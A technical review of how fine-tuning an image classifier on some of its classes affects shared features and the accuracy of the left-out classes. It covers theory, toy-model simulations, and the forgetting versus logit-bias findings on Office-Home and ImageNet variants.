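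Pushing away from a non-target readout shortens a shared feature only if the feature counts in favour of that class. Fur counts against a truck, so a step that lowers the truck logit on dog pictures helps lengthen the fur vector. The total change in length therefore depends on all the classes together. To first order, a feature grows if the label's weight on it exceeds the average weight across classes, where this difference is averaged over the target pictures in proportion to how active the feature is on each.

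### Weight decay, the number of readouts and depth

Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The gradient offsets this shrinkage for an active, useful feature, but an inactive feature receives no gradient and keeps shrinking. If each step removes one part in 100,000, an inactive feature shrinks to 37% of its original length after 100,000 steps. Masip and colleagues therefore list weight decay as a risk for features that are inactive or contribute only weakly. The best case in their theorem holds for plain gradient descent but can fail for regularised training.

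The number of readouts matters because a feature can change only along the readouts in the loss. In a layer with m dimensions, a single readout leaves m − 1 dimensions unchanged. With p readouts, as few as m − p dimensions may stay unchanged, so an active but uninformative feature is less likely to lie within them. The readouts also move during training, so a direction that is unaffected at the start may be affected later.

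The argument gives little reason to expect non-target classes to be unaffected by an all-logit update, however large the layer is. If the zebra class uses stripes, the stripes vector must have a component along the zebra readout, which is one of the p readouts in the loss. A masked update is more likely to leave non-target classes unaffected, because they may use directions that have no component along any target readout.

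The claims about depth have weaker support. In a deep network, each feature vector is computed by all the layers before it rather than stored as a parameter. Masip and colleagues conjecture that changes in several layers compound, and that fading is more likely than a change of direction. They reason that the layers must stay coordinated to preserve a vector's direction, while any one of them can reduce its length. They don't prove this, but their simulations with deeper linear encoders are consistent with it.

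With more than one layer, training can change a feature even while it is inactive. Suppose that two linear layers produce the feature vectors, so that φᵢ = V uᵢ, where uᵢ is feature i's vector in the first layer. If feature i is inactive, uᵢ gets no gradient, but the active features change the matrix V, which moves φᵢ by η w times the sum of (uᵢ · uⱼ) over the active features j, each weighted by its shortfall. An inactive feature therefore stays unchanged only if its first-layer vector is at right angles to those of the features being trained, or if the movements cancel.

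*Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning* (2022) found drift of this kind in a four-layer ReLU network trained on synthetic tasks. The network's version of a known feature moved toward the true feature in stages where it was present and away from it in stages where it was absent. Over many stages, the similarity levelled off at around 0.8. This result contradicts the best case for deep networks, but it doesn't establish that depth is the cause, because the nonlinear units could also contribute.

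*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) presents a different theory, in which greater depth can instead reduce interference between tasks. It relates forgetting under a shared readout to two measures of task similarity. One compares the features that matter for the tasks and the other compares the rules that link features to labels, much as co-activation and contribution do here. Whether depth protects or damages shared features is thus an open question, and the answer may differ between architectures and training methods.

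### What the model leaves out

Masip and colleagues explicitly assume that activations are never negative, that gradient descent adjusts the feature vectors directly, and that the model includes every relevant feature from the start. They also rely on the linear view of features. They hope the qualitative conclusions hold without these assumptions and offer simulations as support.

Direct adjustment is probably the most consequential assumption. It gives each feature its own parameters, so updating the stripes feature can't change the hooves feature. In a real extractor many features share weights, and the two-layer calculation above shows how quickly inactive features then lose their protection.

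The model has a fixed list of features and treats each fᵢ(x) as given, so training can rotate the stripes vector or change its length, but it can't change the pattern that activates it. In a real network, training on tigers might turn a general stripe detector into one that responds only to black stripes on orange fur. A zebra classifier could lose its stripe feature this way without any of the changes that the theorem describes.

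The measure of contribution, β, doesn't subtract averages. If labels are 0 and 1, a feature unrelated to the label therefore still has a β equal to the average label times the average activation. An uninformative feature has a β near zero only if the labels average zero or the feature is almost never active.

### Analyses of two-layer convolutional networks

Two analyses from 2025 derive what small convolutional networks learn from simplified pictures, without the assumption that training adjusts feature vectors directly. Li, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, find that gradient descent favours features with strong signals, even when weaker ones would be more robust. They also find that training on a later task discards features that were useful for an earlier one if they are unrelated to the later task's labels.

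According to Masip and colleagues, the forgetting occurs when an old feature reappears in the new data with a strong signal but no correlation with the labels. This is the same case of an active but uninformative feature, reached from different assumptions. Because Li and colleagues assume that all features are orthogonal, their result also suggests that the damage doesn't require superposition, but it can't show how much worse the damage gets when features overlap.

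In *Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning*, Wan, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe the relation between two tasks by the angle between their signal vectors, the input patterns that carry the label. Forgetting is benign when the angle is acute or slightly obtuse, and harmful when it is more obtuse. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, widens the range of angles for which forgetting is benign.

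The angle combines whether the tasks share patterns with whether those patterns support the same label, which the feature-reader model treats separately. At 90 degrees the tasks share no signal, which resembles the inactive case, and near 180 degrees they share a pattern with reversed labels. But if each task has only one signal vector, the angle cannot represent an old feature that is still common in the new pictures without predicting their labels. That may be why orthogonal tasks look harmless in this analysis while Li and colleagues find forgetting with orthogonal features.

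The feature may also still be present when there is harm at a large obtuse angle. In the one-feature calculation with a reused readout and reversed labels, the feature recovers to a length of 1.05, but the readout ends at −0.95. Every old picture then gets a prediction with the wrong sign, although a new readout could recover the old labels perfectly.

*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) gives the most detailed of these convolutional analyses of amplification. It studies a network with one hidden layer trained on a sequence of two-class tasks, with all the old data kept in the training set. Each task p adds α_p³ A_{p,k} to the signal for task k, with weights that depend on the order of the tasks. α_p is the strength of task p's signal, and A_{p,k} is the inner product of the two tasks' feature vectors. The strength is cubed because the network's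 activation function is cubic, so a signal twice as strong adds eight times as much. If enough related signal accumulates, the network can go from near-chance accuracy on task k to almost no errors. The paper's example is a network that learns cars and then bicycles, where the wheels help with both.

This shows how later training can strengthen a feature that earlier classes use, but the conditions are favourable. Ding and colleagues assume that A_{p,k} is never negative, which excludes reversed roles, and a targeted update has no old data to keep the earlier classes in the loss. Even under favourable conditions, the network can still forget. If the noise it memorises from later tasks outweighs the signal for an earlier one, accuracy on the earlier task falls to near chance. The theorem of Masip and colleagues does not cover this kind of forgetting, because it averages over the whole distribution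 of pictures, while memorised noise comes from chance details of a finite training set.

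## Toy models and small networks

Toy models can extend the single-step formulas to a whole training run, because the experimenter builds the features into the data and can measure each one directly throughout training. However, the inputs are artificial, and each model lacks something a working image classifier has.

### Simulations of the feature-reader model

Masip and colleagues trained their feature-reader model on five tasks in turn. Its layer has 20 dimensions for 80 features, so the features can't all be at right angles to each other. Each task has 100,000 synthetic inputs and its own five readouts, which predict numbers rather than classes. Each feature is absent from 90% of the inputs and has a random strength between 0 and 1 in the rest, so a typical input contains about eight features. They trained the model using Adam, with 10,000 passes over each task's data, and averaged the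 results over five random seeds.

Masip and colleagues varied how many features the tasks share and whether a shared feature plays the same role in each. They measured forgetting as the fraction of a task's original performance that the network loses during later training, averaged over the earlier tasks. They did this once with the task's old readouts and once with a newly trained linear probe.

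| Features in common | Role in later tasks | Forgetting, old readouts | Forgetting, new probe | Change in feature length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | opposed | 0.33 | 0.16 | +44% |
| all | uninformative | 0.36 | – | – |
| all | identical | 0.21 | near 0 | +44% |
| half | uninformative | 0.26 | 0.12 | – |
| none | any | near 0 | – | – |

When the tasks have no features in common, almost nothing changes, as the theorem predicts. When the roles are identical, the new probe shows that the features are still intact, so the loss comes from growth in the features that the old readouts don't account for. If every feature grew by 44%, an old readout would overshoot every label by 44%, and its squared error would be 19% of the average squared label. Dividing the readout's weights by 1.44 would remove this error.

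This amplification should harm a classifier less than a readout that predicts a number, because multiplying all the logits by 1.44 changes their values but not which is highest. It can change a classifier's answer only if some features grow more than others, or if some readouts adapt while others don't. It is also easy to miss, because centred kernel alignment, a popular measure of how similar two sets of activations are, ignores changes in overall scale and so stayed high in this condition.

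The features grew by the same amount under opposed roles, yet even the new probe lost 0.16, so growth alone can't explain the loss. Masip and colleagues attribute it to a rearrangement of the feature vectors, which disrupts how the old arrangement cancelled interference. They give the example of a task that needs a positive weight on one feature and a negative weight on another. They argue that the network cannot recover the old task if the inner product of the two features' vectors becomes positive.

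Two features considered on their own can still be recovered with opposite signs when their vectors have a positive inner product, but recovery tends to be noisier. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and the task needs weights of +1 and −1. The shortest readout that works has a length of 1.12 if the inner product is −0.6 and 2.24 if it is +0.6. The longer readout will tend to pick up about twice as much interference from the other 78 features.

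The 0.03 difference between uninformative and opposed features is small. When the tasks shared half their features, the new probe recovered a little more than half of the apparent loss.

Forgetting got worse with depth when Masip and colleagues replaced the single layer of feature vectors with a stack of linear layers. Such a stack can compute only what a single linear layer can, so any difference comes from how training moves the weights. When later tasks activated the old features without using them, allocated capacity collapsed in the deeper stacks. When the tasks shared no features, most of the capacity survived, but the inactive features grew and the old readouts no longer decoded them correctly. This agrees with the two-layer calculation above, in which training on active features also moves inactive ones.

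Adding readouts had a similar effect on tasks with common features. Five readouts can leave 15 of the 20 dimensions unchanged during one task, but the four tasks after the first have 20 readouts in total, enough to change every dimension.

These simulations resemble a masked update more than an all-logit one, because each task gets new readouts and nothing in its loss pushes features away from the old readouts. But a masked softmax would still behave differently. Its errors sum to zero, so masked training on dogs and cats can move the fur vector only along the difference between the dog and cat readouts. In the simulations, an uninformative feature's movement isn't limited in this way.

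### Task similarity in teacher-student models

In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained a student network on two tasks in turn, each labeled by a different fixed teacher network. Choosing the teachers' weights let them make the tasks similar in their features, in their readouts (how each task uses its features), or in both. When the tasks depended on similar features, forgetting of the first task was greatest at intermediate task similarity.

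In *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, Hiratani (2024) analysed a linear version of the problem. Remembering the old task and learning the new one both suffered most when the tasks had similar input features but dissimilar readouts. Dissimilar features with similar readouts did relatively little harm.

Masip and colleagues cite both papers in support of their own result, which does show the same pattern. A feature is most at risk when it is active in the new data but the new labels don't use it in the old way. A single scale of "task similarity" can therefore mislead. Tasks in the middle of the scale may share half their features, or share all of them but use them in different roles, and the simulations showed different amounts of forgetting in the two cases (0.26 and 0.36).

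### Four classes in a plane

None of these tasks tests whether training can improve a class that is missing from the data. Mai and colleagues test this with a four-class example in two dimensions, where a plot can show every feature vector. In their example, the features of each missing class follow those of the nearest trained class. The classes are small clouds of points around (10, 2), (10, 3), (10, 7) and (10, 8). The network has two hidden units and four outputs. Its hidden weights stay fixed during the first round of training, so each point's features are its coordinates.

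The new style moves two of the clouds left and the other two right, all by the same distance. Mai and colleagues then fine-tune the whole network on two classes, one that moved left and one that moved right. Each missing class therefore moved the same way as one of the trained classes, which a real change of style would not guarantee.

Mai and colleagues attribute the result to the inner products between inputs. In this example, though, these products are nearly the same for near and far classes, because the first coordinate contributes about 100 to each. Before the shift, the class at (10, 7) has an inner product of 121 with the class at (10, 3) and 114 with the class at (10, 2). A single fine-tuning step would therefore give that class a nearly even mixture of both corrections. The neat pattern in the plot probably depends on differences that build up over the 100 epochs of fine-tuning.

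### Training on one attribute of a picture

Unlike the feature-reader model, a real extractor has to compute its features, and some are much harder to compute than others. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this in convolutional networks, using pictures that each show one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained a network to classify one attribute while the other two varied independently, then froze it and trained linear probes to read all three attributes from its upper layers.

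The probe identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an older image classifier, and identified shape and texture above the chance rate of 14%. Training the network to classify one attribute raised the probe's accuracy on that attribute, unless it was already perfect, and lowered its accuracy on the other two, though both stayed above chance. Hermann and Lampinen found the same pattern in ResNet-50, a deeper network, and in a second set of pictures where many small letters form one large letter.

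They call the losses suppression, but they measured probe accuracy rather than the strength of a feature. Probe accuracy can fall even when a feature stays just as strong, because the feature may become harder to read when other features grow around it. Their training also used weight decay, which could account for some of the losses.

When two attributes always matched, so that either was enough to predict the label, the networks relied much more on one of them. They used colour more than shape and shape more than texture, which matches how easily the probe could read these attributes before training. In some layers, the less-used attribute became harder to read than in the untrained network. The feature-reader theorem explains why training might leave a redundant feature unchanged, as with the whiskers that appear in the same pictures as stripes. It doesn't explain why such a feature should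 get worse, so weight decay or weights shared by several features may have contributed.

Hermann and Lampinen varied the chance that a second attribute matched the trained one. Training made the second attribute harder to read by about the same amount at nearly every level of correlation. It became slightly easier to read than before training only when the chance of a match reached 90%.

Another experiment used a small network and lists of 32 binary inputs. Half of each list carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which requires an exclusive-or, a rule that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature once the easy feature agreed 80% of the time. So contribution alone does not decide which feature grows. A model that is given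 its features ready-made can't reproduce this result, because none of its features is harder to compute than another.

All these networks started from random weights, so the experiments show which features training selects. This is related to, but different from, how a targeted update changes a feature already in use.

### When every feature has its own output

Training does not push a network to preserve irrelevant attributes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) made every feature relevant by giving each its own output. In the simplest case, one output gives the value of a single binary input and another indicates whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The network learned to compute both with perfect accuracy on new data.

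Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explains, and the easy feature explained far more than the hard one. When they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, the points fell into two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature was barely visible. Someone who saw only the plot could conclude that the network had never learned the hard feature.

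In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, the network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variation that this feature explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving on the hard feature. They suggest some "cooperative pressure" between the two. If they are right, learning one output can amplify a feature that serves another output, even when that other output is already correct. But the network was still being trained on the easy output throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning the hard output from the effect of this continued training.

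Learning order explains part of the difference in strength between the easy and hard features. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest of the gap seems to come from the measurement, because a network can build a hard feature from intermediate patterns in several ways. When Lampinen and colleagues counted the variation due to every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared if they had trained the hard feature first, but a large gap remained if they had trained the two features together.

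Networks also represent rarer features more weakly. Lampinen and colleagues compared features that were equally difficult but appeared in either half or a tenth of the inputs. The rarer features explained less of the variation in the network's representations, although the network computed them just as accurately.

The bias towards easy features is not universal. When trained to classify colour, texture and shape at once, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which add connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they learned it most slowly. In the small binary networks, combining the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, produced a slight bias towards the hard feature by the end of training. The shared features that dominate may therefore depend on the architecture and the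 optimiser as well as on the classes.

*Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, warns that these imbalances can influence what a network learns next. It also notes that the analysis of hard features depended heavily on knowing the answer in advance. Counting every pattern that could encode a feature is feasible with four binary inputs but impractical for most natural systems. In a real classifier, a weak feature that matters to a non-target class could easily go unnoticed both before and after an update.

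### Subliminal learning with handwritten digits

*Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), includes an experiment that isolates the effect of shared features unusually well. The paper is mostly about language models, but this experiment uses a small network and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. A first copy, the teacher, learns to classify digits with a loss that includes only the ten digit outputs. The auxiliary outputs also change, because they are computed from the same features, which change during training.

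A second copy, the student, starts from the teacher's initial random weights and learns to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on pictures of random noise. Although the student never trains on digits or digit labels, it classifies more than 50% of the test digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. The effect disappears when the student starts from different random weights.

The student's digit readouts receive no gradient, because the auxiliary outputs don't depend on them. They keep their random starting values, so the whole improvement must come from the features. This works because the teacher began with the same readouts, and its training shaped the features to suit readouts close to those values. A student with different random readouts doesn't have this match between features and readouts.

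Cloud, Le and colleagues also prove a theorem about a single small step, and a short calculation shows why it holds. Let δ be the change in the teacher's parameters during its own training, and let J be the table of derivatives of the auxiliary outputs with respect to the parameters. If δ is small, the teacher's auxiliary outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. One step on the squared difference then changes the student's parameters by

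Δθ = η JᵀJδ

The inner product of this change with δ is η|Jδ|², so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction unless Jδ is zero. If δ was a small gradient step on the digit loss, the student's step also lowers that loss. The argument holds whatever the training pictures show, which is why training on noise can work. But the teacher and student must share a starting point, because otherwise the difference between their outputs isn't Jδ.

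In classifier terms, the auxiliary outputs are the targets and the ten digits are the non-target classes, which improve without being trained directly. The teacher's auxiliary outputs carry traces of what it learned about digits. Ordinary labels would not produce this benefit, because a label such as "dog" carries no information about how another network learned to recognise foxes. The theorem also does not determine the size of the effect, since it covers one small step and the student took many.

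### Assigning digits to separate parts of a network

If training on one class affects other classes through shared features, keeping the features of different classes separate might prevent this. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Gradient Routing* by masking the gradient. The network computes its outputs as usual, but during the backward pass the mask blocks the gradient from parts of a layer that the experimenter chooses for each training example.

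One experiment restricted where gradients could flow in an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the picture from the list. The list had 32 numbers. For pictures of the digits 0 to 4, the gradient could pass only through the first 16, and for 5 to 9 only through the last 16. A penalty on the size of the numbers encouraged the two halves to specialise.

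To check the result, Cloud and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from only the bottom half of the encoding, which this training did not affect. Over 20 runs, this decoder could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4. The main decoder, which used both halves, reconstructed all the digits well. Cloud and colleagues also extended the method to a ResNet that classifies photos.

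The digits do not separate like this by themselves. An autoencoder trained on only one group of digits could also reconstruct the other group with low error, presumably because both groups consist of similar strokes. With separate halves, the network shares fewer features between the groups and may have to learn similar strokes twice.

The separation also applies only to the encoding. When the network trains on a 3, the mask keeps the gradient from passing through the bottom half, but the step still changes the encoder's earlier layers. Those layers also process every 8, so the bottom half's response to an 8 can change. Finding out how much protection the split gives would require training the finished network further on 0 to 4 and measuring the effect on 5 to 9.

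## Fine-tuning an image classifier on part of its classes

Researchers who fine-tune an image classifier usually judge its features by its accuracy, because nobody has a full list of the features in a working classifier. Two teams that shared many members, based mainly at Ohio State University, studied almost the same problem and explained it differently. The 2023 paper described the lost accuracy on classes left out of fine-tuning as forgetting. The 2024 paper argued that the network still distinguishes those classes well but scores them too low.

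### The loss as forgetting

In *Holistic Transfer*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023) begin with an ecologist who wants to adapt a species classifier to a newly installed camera. Some species don't walk past the camera during the first weeks, but the classifier must still recognise them when they turn up. The ecologist has the trained classifier but not its original training data.

The main experiments use Office-Home, which has images of 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photos. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on one style, fine-tuned it on 30 of the classes in another style, and tested it on all 65 classes in the new style. Averaged over six pairs of styles, accuracy on the 35 classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 65.7% to 22.4%. When the style changed from real-world photos to clip art, it fell from 49.3% to 6.3%. Average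 accuracy over all 65 classes was 63.9% before fine-tuning and 53.5% after.

A smaller experiment shows how dangerous such an error could be. Tu and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. They chose six pairs of fungi, each with one toxic and one non-toxic species, and fine-tuned CLIP on the non-toxic species only. Accuracy on those species rose from 23% to 63%, but the share of toxic fungi that CLIP classified as non-toxic rose from 47% to 97%.

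They call the loss catastrophic forgetting, the usual name for an abrupt loss of old abilities during new training. Their remedy tries to train the network on the new style without biasing it toward the 30 classes in the training data. Freezing the readouts alone raised non-target accuracy on Office-Home from 22.4% to 43.4%. They then replaced ordinary gradient descent with leave-out local SGD, which repeatedly trains ten copies of the network briefly and averages the changes. Each copy trains without three of the target classes, chosen at random. The copies should learn the same style but different class biases, which partly cancel in the average. This raised non-target accuracy to 54.0%. But all ten copies lack the same 35 non-target classes, so averaging can't remove a shared bias against those classes.

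The last two parts of the remedy are penalties. One discourages the features from collapsing into a few dimensions, which Tu and colleagues had observed during fine-tuning. The other, selective distillation, keeps the softmax over the non-target logits close to the original network's for the same picture. The full remedy reached 66.5% accuracy on the non-target classes and 72.0% overall, compared with about 84% for a network fine-tuned on all 65 classes.

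The distillation penalty compares only the non-target logits with one another, so subtracting a constant from all of them doesn't change it. Yet when Tu and colleagues added it to plain training with frozen readouts, non-target accuracy rose from 43.4% to 57.4%. Either part of the accuracy lost without the penalty came from changed relations among the non-target classes, or the penalty also limited the general shift by holding the features in place.

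### Which part of the classifier fails

Mai and colleagues kept this setting and studied what the fine-tuning had damaged. They used Office-Home again and added two larger sets, ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-S, which contains 50,000 sketches of all 1,000 classes. For the two ImageNet sets, they started from a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photos. They also fine-tuned CLIP on eight tasks from VTAB, a benchmark that includes flowers, pets, textures and satellite images. CLIP has no fixed readouts, so they converted each class name into a vector with CLIP's text encoder and used these vectors as the starting readouts.

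By default, they picked about half of the classes at random as targets and trained every layer for 20 to 50 passes over the data. The softmax included all the classes, so each step was an all-logit update.

To locate the fault, they split the softmax as described earlier, measured accuracy among the non-target classes alone, and ran the nearest-class-mean test. These are the average results on non-target pictures, in per cent:

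| Test | ImageNet-R and S | Office-Home | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy, choosing among all classes | 23.8 → 3.5 | 65.5 → 22.4 | 57.4 → 39.1 |
| accuracy, choosing among non-target classes | 27.1 → 46.6 | 71.5 → 73.7 | 64.6 → 68.9 |
| nearest class mean, all classes | 32.5 → 50.5 | 73.7 → 75.8 | 77.2 → 80.5 |

(The averages in the middle row, and the last figure for VTAB, come from adding up the results for the separate datasets.)

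On ImageNet-S, the fine-tuned network ranks the correct class first among the non-target classes for 55% of the non-target pictures, but it gives the correct answer for only 5%. In about nine out of ten cases where it ranks the correct class first among the non-target classes, some target class has a higher logit. Mai and colleagues also found that the logits of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong non-target class both fell steadily during training, while the gap between them stayed about the same.

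Mai and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities between the non-target readouts before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means no change, the result was 0.998 or more, which fits the earlier observation that these readouts move in nearly the same direction. The pattern among the target readouts changed more (0.97 to 0.98), because training has to separate those classes from each other.

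On their conference poster, Mai and colleagues list forgetting as the "superficial cause" of the accuracy drop and biased logits as the "root cause". They checked whether the bias came from the length of the readouts, since the target readouts grow much longer during fine-tuning. Length explained little of it. A classifier that gives every readout the same length raised non-target accuracy from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home and from 3.5% to 3.8% on the ImageNet sets. Most of the bias must therefore come from the angles between the readouts and the activation vectors, either of which can change direction.

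Their version of the nearest-class-mean test scales each test picture's activation vector to length 1. The test can show that pictures of a class lie closer in direction to their own class's average than to other classes' averages. Amplifying or suppressing all the features equally would not change the result, so features can score better on this test without being stronger.

### Adding a constant to the missing classes

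Calibration corrects logit bias by adding the same number, γ, to every non-target logit. The difficulty is choosing γ without labelled pictures of the non-target classes in the new style.

Mai and colleagues propose two ways to estimate γ. One, the average logit gap, uses the training pictures of the target classes. For each picture, it subtracts the average logit of the non-target classes from the average logit of the wrong target classes. All of these classes are wrong for the picture, so the two averages should be similar in a network without bias, and they were before fine-tuning. The estimate of γ is the mean difference over the training pictures.

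Pseudo cross-validation treats some of the target classes as missing, fine-tunes the original network on the rest, and finds the γ that balances accuracy between the two groups. The user repeats this three times with different splits, then applies the resulting γ to the network fine-tuned on all the target data.

For comparison, Mai and colleagues also chose γ with the help of the test pictures, which gives an estimate of the best that a constant can do. Each cell below gives accuracy on target pictures, then on non-target pictures, with every class allowed as an answer:

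| Classifier | ImageNet-R and S | Office-Home | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 23.5 / 23.8 | 61.8 / 65.5 | 59.3 / 57.4 |
| fine-tuned | 81.3 / 3.5 | 88.3 / 22.4 | 86.4 / 39.1 |
| with average logit gap | 80.3 / 30.5 | 87.7 / 44.9 | 85.3 / 48.2 |
| with pseudo cross-validation | 60.1 / 54.0 | 82.3 / 63.1 | 47.1 / 67.8 |
| with γ chosen on test data | 73.6 / 47.6 | 79.1 / 66.9 | 75.6 / 62.8 |
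| method of Tu and colleagues | 62.1 / 23.1 | 78.2 / 66.6 | 83.9 / 43.5 |
| fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 / 69.8 | 81.2 / 82.9 | 79.8 / 81.3 |

A single number recovers most of the apparent loss. It does about as well as the four-part remedy on Office-Home and much better on the ImageNet sets. Finding the number also takes almost no computation, at least in the version with the logit gap.

That version hardly reduces accuracy on the target classes, but it consistently corrects too little, possibly because it measures the gap on training pictures. On a training picture of a dog, the gradient has also pushed down the cat logit, because cat is a wrong answer there. No step has pushed down the cat logit on a picture of a fox, so the true gap may be wider. Pseudo cross-validation comes closer on Office-Home but corrects far too much on VTAB, where target accuracy falls below its level before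 fine-tuning, and accuracy over all classes drops from 62.8% without any correction to 57.4%. The information is often still in the network, but neither method reliably retrieves it.

The published results for the ImageNet sets are inconsistent. Adding γ to every non-target logit doesn't change the order of those logits, so no γ can raise accuracy on the non-target classes above what the classifier gets when it chooses only among them. The Office-Home and VTAB results stay below this limit. On the ImageNet sets, the limit averages 46.6%, but the published results with γ are 47.6% and 54.0%. The two calculations perhaps treat the 800 ImageNet classes missing from ImageNet-R differently. The recovery from 3.5% is too large for this discrepancy to reverse the conclusion, but the exact size of the recovery on the ImageNet sets is uncertain.

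The choice of γ trades accuracy on one group of classes against accuracy on the other, so Mai and colleagues also varied γ over its whole range and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The area under this curve summarises the classifier's performance without depending on a particular γ. On the ImageNet sets, the area was 0.083 before fine-tuning, 0.439 after fine-tuning, and 0.317 for the method of Tu and colleagues. On Office-Home, the values were 0.499, 0.632 and 0.618 respectively.

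### Freezing the readouts or the features

Tu and colleagues considered it crucial to freeze the readouts, and their accuracy figures support that. Mai and colleagues repeated the comparison with measures that ignore logit bias, and the advantage disappeared:

| Training | area, ImageNet sets | nearest class mean, ImageNet sets | area, Office-Home | nearest class mean, Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
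| none | 0.083 | 32.5% | 0.499 | 73.7% |
| all layers | 0.439 | 50.5% | 0.632 | 75.8% |
| readouts frozen | 0.356 | 36.3% | 0.603 | 69.5% |
| features frozen | 0.218 | 32.5% | 0.595 | 73.7% |

On Office-Home, training with frozen readouts made the features worse for the non-target classes. On the ImageNet sets it still improved them, but by less than 4 points instead of 18. Mai and colleagues suggest that the loss rewards any change that lowers the non-target logits on target pictures. Trainable readouts can make much of that change, but when they are frozen, it has to come from the features.

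The gradient formula gives this suggestion some support. Freezing the readouts starts to affect the features on the second step, because the gradient at the activation vector depends only on the readouts' current values, which are the same on the first step either way. In the earlier example, one all-logit step on the tiger photo lowers its zebra probability from 0.47 to 0.40 if the readouts move too, but only to 0.42 if they are frozen. With frozen readouts, the next step therefore pushes the features away from the zebra readout slightly harder, and over thousands of steps such differences could become large.

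Whether freezing helps therefore depends on the measure. It reduces the visible bias, which is why accuracy on the non-target classes doubled for Tu and colleagues, but it can also result in worse features. A user who plans to correct the logits afterwards would do better to train every layer.

In the CLIP experiments, however, freezing the readouts made almost no difference. Average non-target accuracy fell from 52.3% to 34.9% with frozen readouts and to 34.8% with trained ones. Since frozen readouts can't acquire a bias, the feature extractor must have caused the whole loss in that condition, either by turning activation vectors towards the target readouts or by making the non-target classes harder to separate. The term "logit bias" describes the change in the scores without identifying which layer caused it.

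When the features are frozen, the nearest-class-mean score can't change, so any gain in the area under the curve comes from the readouts. On Office-Home, retraining the readouts alone produced almost three quarters of the gain from training every layer (0.096 out of 0.133). On the ImageNet sets, retraining them produced under two fifths. The area also includes accuracy on the target classes, so a rise in it doesn't by itself show that anything improved for the other classes.

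### Similar classes, few classes and other optimisers

Choosing the target classes at random makes the test easier, because almost every missing class is then similar to one of the trained classes. Real users, however, often have data for a group of similar classes. Mai and colleagues imitated this on ImageNet-S with groups from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. In one series the targets were the 118 dog classes, then 218 mammals, then 398 animals. In another they were 124 devices, then 350 kinds of instrument and equipment, then 522 artefacts. On Office-Home they picked classes close together in the original network's feature space.

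Fine-tuning still improved both the area under the curve and the features for the missing classes, but the area rose less than with random targets. This is expected from the one-step formula for a linear layer, because a correction learned from sketches of dogs has less in common with a sketch of a truck than with a sketch of a wolf.

Gains were also smaller with fewer target classes, especially on Office-Home, and Mai and colleagues concede that the method needs improvement when there are very few. Training on animals did not erase what the model had learned about vehicles in these runs, a common worry that their division of classes by similarity helps to address. But the classes most similar to the targets may be most at risk, and an average over several hundred missing classes could hide damage to a few of them.

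The comparison of optimisers described earlier used the area under the curve on Office-Home, with learning rates from a hundredth to ten times the default. Adam may have needed gentler settings than gradient descent with momentum because it enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients. Parameters that matter little for the target pictures, including some that the missing classes depend on, then move further than they would under plain gradient descent. Mai and colleagues don't test this explanation.

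### Better features, or familiarity with a new style?

In all of these experiments, the fine-tuning images are of a different kind from the ones the network was first trained on. If a network trained on photos is fine-tuned on sketches of dogs and chairs, it may learn how edges and shading work in sketches, which would also help it recognize sketches of trucks. That improvement would be real, but it would be weak evidence about what happens when a user fine-tunes a network already trained on photos with more photos of dogs.

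To settle this, one could fine-tune an ImageNet classifier on new photos of half its classes and run the nearest-class-mean test on photos of the other half. Mai and colleagues do not include this control in their main experiments or appendix.

Their results for the separate pairs of styles on Office-Home give some indication. The original network's accuracy on the new style, before any fine-tuning, shows roughly how unfamiliar that style is:

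| Original style → new style | accuracy before fine-tuning | change in nearest-class-mean score, non-target classes |
|---|---|---|
| art → clip art | 47.1% | +2.6 |
| real-world → clip art | 51.1% | +3.8 |
| real-world → art | 65.6% | +1.9 |
| art → product | 67.5% | +2.9 |
| art → real-world | 72.7% | −0.3 |
| real-world → product | 78.9% | −0.6 |

The features improved for the four less familiar styles and got slightly worse for the two most familiar ones. Each pair had roughly 700 non-target test pictures, so the two falls come from only a handful of pictures and are better evidence for no gain than for harm. The gain was much larger on the ImageNet sets, where the original network got only 24% right, which fits the same pattern. Six pairs is a small sample, and a network that starts with good features has less room to improve. But the score for art to product started higher (80.3%) than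 the score for art to real-world (77.8%) and still rose, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

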